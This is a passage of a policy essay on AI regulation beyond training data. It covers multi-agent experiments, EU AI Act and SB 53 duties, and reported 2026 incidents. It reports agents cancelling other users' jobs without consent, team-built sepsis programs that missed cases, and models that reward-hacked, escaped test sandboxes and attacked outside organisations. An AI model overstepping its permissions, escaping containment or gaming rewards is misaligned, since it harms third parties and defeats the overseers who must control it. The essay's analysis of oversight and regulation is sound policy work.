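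The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 labelled patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others. Their assigned goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

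The researchers designed the task so that no program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient on average, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

Programs written by a team of agents usually caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The average gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

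Srinivasan and colleagues trace most of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group are slow to help in an emergency. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than the single agent. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the team. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they accounted for 84% of it.

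That calculation can't prove what caused the gap, because the runs may differ in other ways and the model reading the transcripts knew how each run had ended. Changing how the team was organized gives stronger evidence. When the project manager made one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit any file, the team's score rose by about 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to about 32 points. Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped.

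The safer and the more dangerous programs came from the same models and the same patient records, so an auditor could have checked Claude's training data and all 400 records without learning which programs would be dangerous.

The size of the effect is hard to predict. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in this task, and was a consistent explanation only for Opus 4.7. All the models were versions of Claude, and the tasks forced a conflict that real projects may avoid. Users often want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but this becomes dangerous when nobody is assigned to check the whole project.

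### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studies agents that work for different people who need the same limited resource. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compares a single agent acting for everyone with a group in which each person has their own agent.

In one setting, four to sixteen researchers share an overnight computing allowance too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would achieve. With Claude Opus 5, one agent acting for everyone reached 64%, while separate agents reached 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Agents in larger groups were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents did anything in groups of four, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen.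 Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent, which Opus 5 never did.

The comparison somewhat favours the single agent, because it receives everyone's requests in one place, but missing information does not explain all of the difference. In another setting, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and the agents had to move a routine appointment to fit each of them in. Some patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to book such a patient in time, one of the agents had all the relevant facts by the end.

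Better instructions solved much of this problem. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the 84.3% for a single agent without these instructions.

In a third setting, people's assistants fill a shared food order or book a trip together, and one person makes a specific request, such as having only a side dish. An assistant often checked out before it had seen the message containing that request. The researchers repeated runs in which such a request had failed, both with and without software that blocked checkout until the assistant had read its messages. With Opus 5, the request succeeded in 73.1% of the runs repeated with the block and 45.5% of those repeated without it.

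More training might also help, and Paliskara and colleagues suggest teaching agents to consider other agents and their users. But the instructions and the checkout block improved results without changing the model or its training data. No single remedy worked everywhere. Putting one agent in charge helped with the computing allowance, but letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference to the shared orders.

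For systems like these, a regulator could ask for tests with as many agents as customers use, logs of the agents' actions and messages to each other, and the name of whoever is responsible for the overall result. If the agents come from different companies, no one company can easily run such a test, so the regulator may do better to ask the business that operates the shared calendar or ordering system.

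### Legal duties that go beyond data

The law already requires some of this evidence. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to "perform consistently" in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The threats it lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

*Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, which includes trying to make them misbehave and documenting the results. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks providers must address. A voluntary EU code of practice includes a safety and security chapter to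 help them comply.

These duties don't lag behind the ones about data. In both parts of the Act, the two kinds apply from the same dates.

| Duty in the AI Act | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
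| Public summary of training content | Providers of all general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Model evaluation and risk reduction | Providers of models with systemic risk | August 2025 |

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, but only providers whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The provider of a smaller model that flatters users or invents facts may therefore have to publish the summary but have no legal duty to test for either failure.

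The rules cover rewards in less depth than attacks. Providers of general-purpose models must state in their technical documentation what the model is designed to optimise for, which gives a regulator a starting point. But a general description would not reveal that a model could replace the tests used to grade it. Interactions between agents are even harder to cover, because Article 55 requires an evaluation of the model, and the sepsis experiment suggests that results for one agent can be a poor guide to results for a team of nine.

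California has a similar law, SB 53, signed in 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that computing power used for retraining counts toward the size threshold for models covered by SB 53, and that an Illinois law applies to development as well as release. But it adds that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still depend on a company deploying its model.

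### Does attention to data crowd out other risks?

Critics of the data-centric framing sometimes also claim that focusing on data draws attention away from everything else. Counting what policy documents cover can't establish this causal claim.

Someone could make such counts by matching the documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to the risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Suppose 80 of 100 documents dealt with privacy and 20 with loss of control. Coverage would be uneven, but the people who drafted the 80 privacy documents might never have written about loss of control anyway, perhaps because privacy harms were already familiar to them or because their agency has no power over anything else. A count also gives a document with one sentence on a risk the same weight as a document with a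 chapter on it.

Evidence that data rules displace testing would have to show a trade-off. For example, laws with more provisions on data might have fewer on testing than similar laws, or an agency might cut its testing staff after taking on data inspections. The AI Act does not fit that pattern, since it imposes duties on both data and testing. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the first requests for information under the new enforcement powers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright together.

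Some influential documents now give data low priority or leave it out. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their international report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It has a chapter on loss of control but no longer covers bias, privacy and copyright, as the 2025 edition did. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a university course that sorts AI failures into five types: flawed data, flawed goals, flawed generalization, flawed human use and flawed oversight. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the concern is AI systems that get round the safeguards in tests.

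The best argument that data rules displace other scrutiny is that regulators have limited time. The Next Web reported that the EU unit responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models had 36 people in the summer of 2026. Reading training summaries leaves them less time to examine test results. This makes a trade-off plausible, but the number of staff doesn't show how they divide their time. Engineers at AI companies could also prepare for data inspections at the expense of testing, but policy documents wouldn't show this. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that the rules cover rewards and interactions between agents less than they cover data.

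### What the EU asked after agents escaped

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July 2026 after two serious incidents that summer, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

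On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. This account comes from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies, but she said the requests covered evaluation by outsiders, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

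None of these three subjects is training data. Besides asking for documents, the Commission can require technical access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) presents the regulation that sets out how this works, which has been in force since 10 August. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web said a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation.

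By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The causes of the two incidents are only partly known. According to Huxiu's commentary, OpenAI's report of 26 August listed reward hacking and excessive persistence among the ways its models misbehaved, and said the models were running with reduced safeguards. Those terms describe the models' behavior without establishing which part of training was responsible, so they don't rule out a contribution from data. The models could also escape only because the test environment failed to contain them, which is a security fault whatever caused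 their behavior.

### The dispute over research

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that models used for "research, development or prototyping" before that point fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. On this reading, a model that escapes during internal testing is not yet subject to the Act. Huxiu takes this view in its commentary and calls the exclusion a structural gap. The same gap applies to data rules, because the duty to publish a summary of training data also begins only when a company places a model on the market.

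According to MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, the exemption for research and testing does not cover testing in the real world. A model that breaks into another company's computers affects the real world, but its developers meant to test it in isolation, and it is unclear how the provision applies to such an accident.

The other argument relies on the wording of Article 55. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the article, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of these models, as well as from their sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company could answer that "development" covers only models it goes on to release, and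 legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers internal research.

Politicians disagree about whether the law needs to change. In October, Virkkunen called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). MLex reports that some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act should be updated to cover models still being tested. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, they would probably be the first real test of the exemption.

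### What only data records can show

Testing also misses some problems. Suppose a hospital gives a company patient records without permission, and the company trains a model that never reveals them and makes excellent diagnoses. The patients have still lost control of their records. The model's performance does not excuse that, and no test of its behaviour would reveal it.

Copyright is similar. If a model never quotes a novelist's books, she can't tell from the model whether the company copied them. For these purposes, the training data is the right thing to inspect, because the possible wrong is in how the company obtained and used the data.

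Provenance records, which show where data came from and what happened to it, also help with safety. They may give the only practical warning of a trait hidden in lists of numbers, and they can help investigators after a failure. If a model turns out to have a backdoor, a company with good records can trace the poisoned documents to their source and find the other models trained on them.

Some data governance specialists are extending this kind of record-keeping to what AI systems do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that the field developed to manage stored records and must now also govern what systems infer, generate, remember and act on. It proposes an auditable record that links the source data to each decision, the resulting action and its effects, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. In the sepsis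 experiment, such a record could have shown whether any agent had tested the finished program before the team handed it over.
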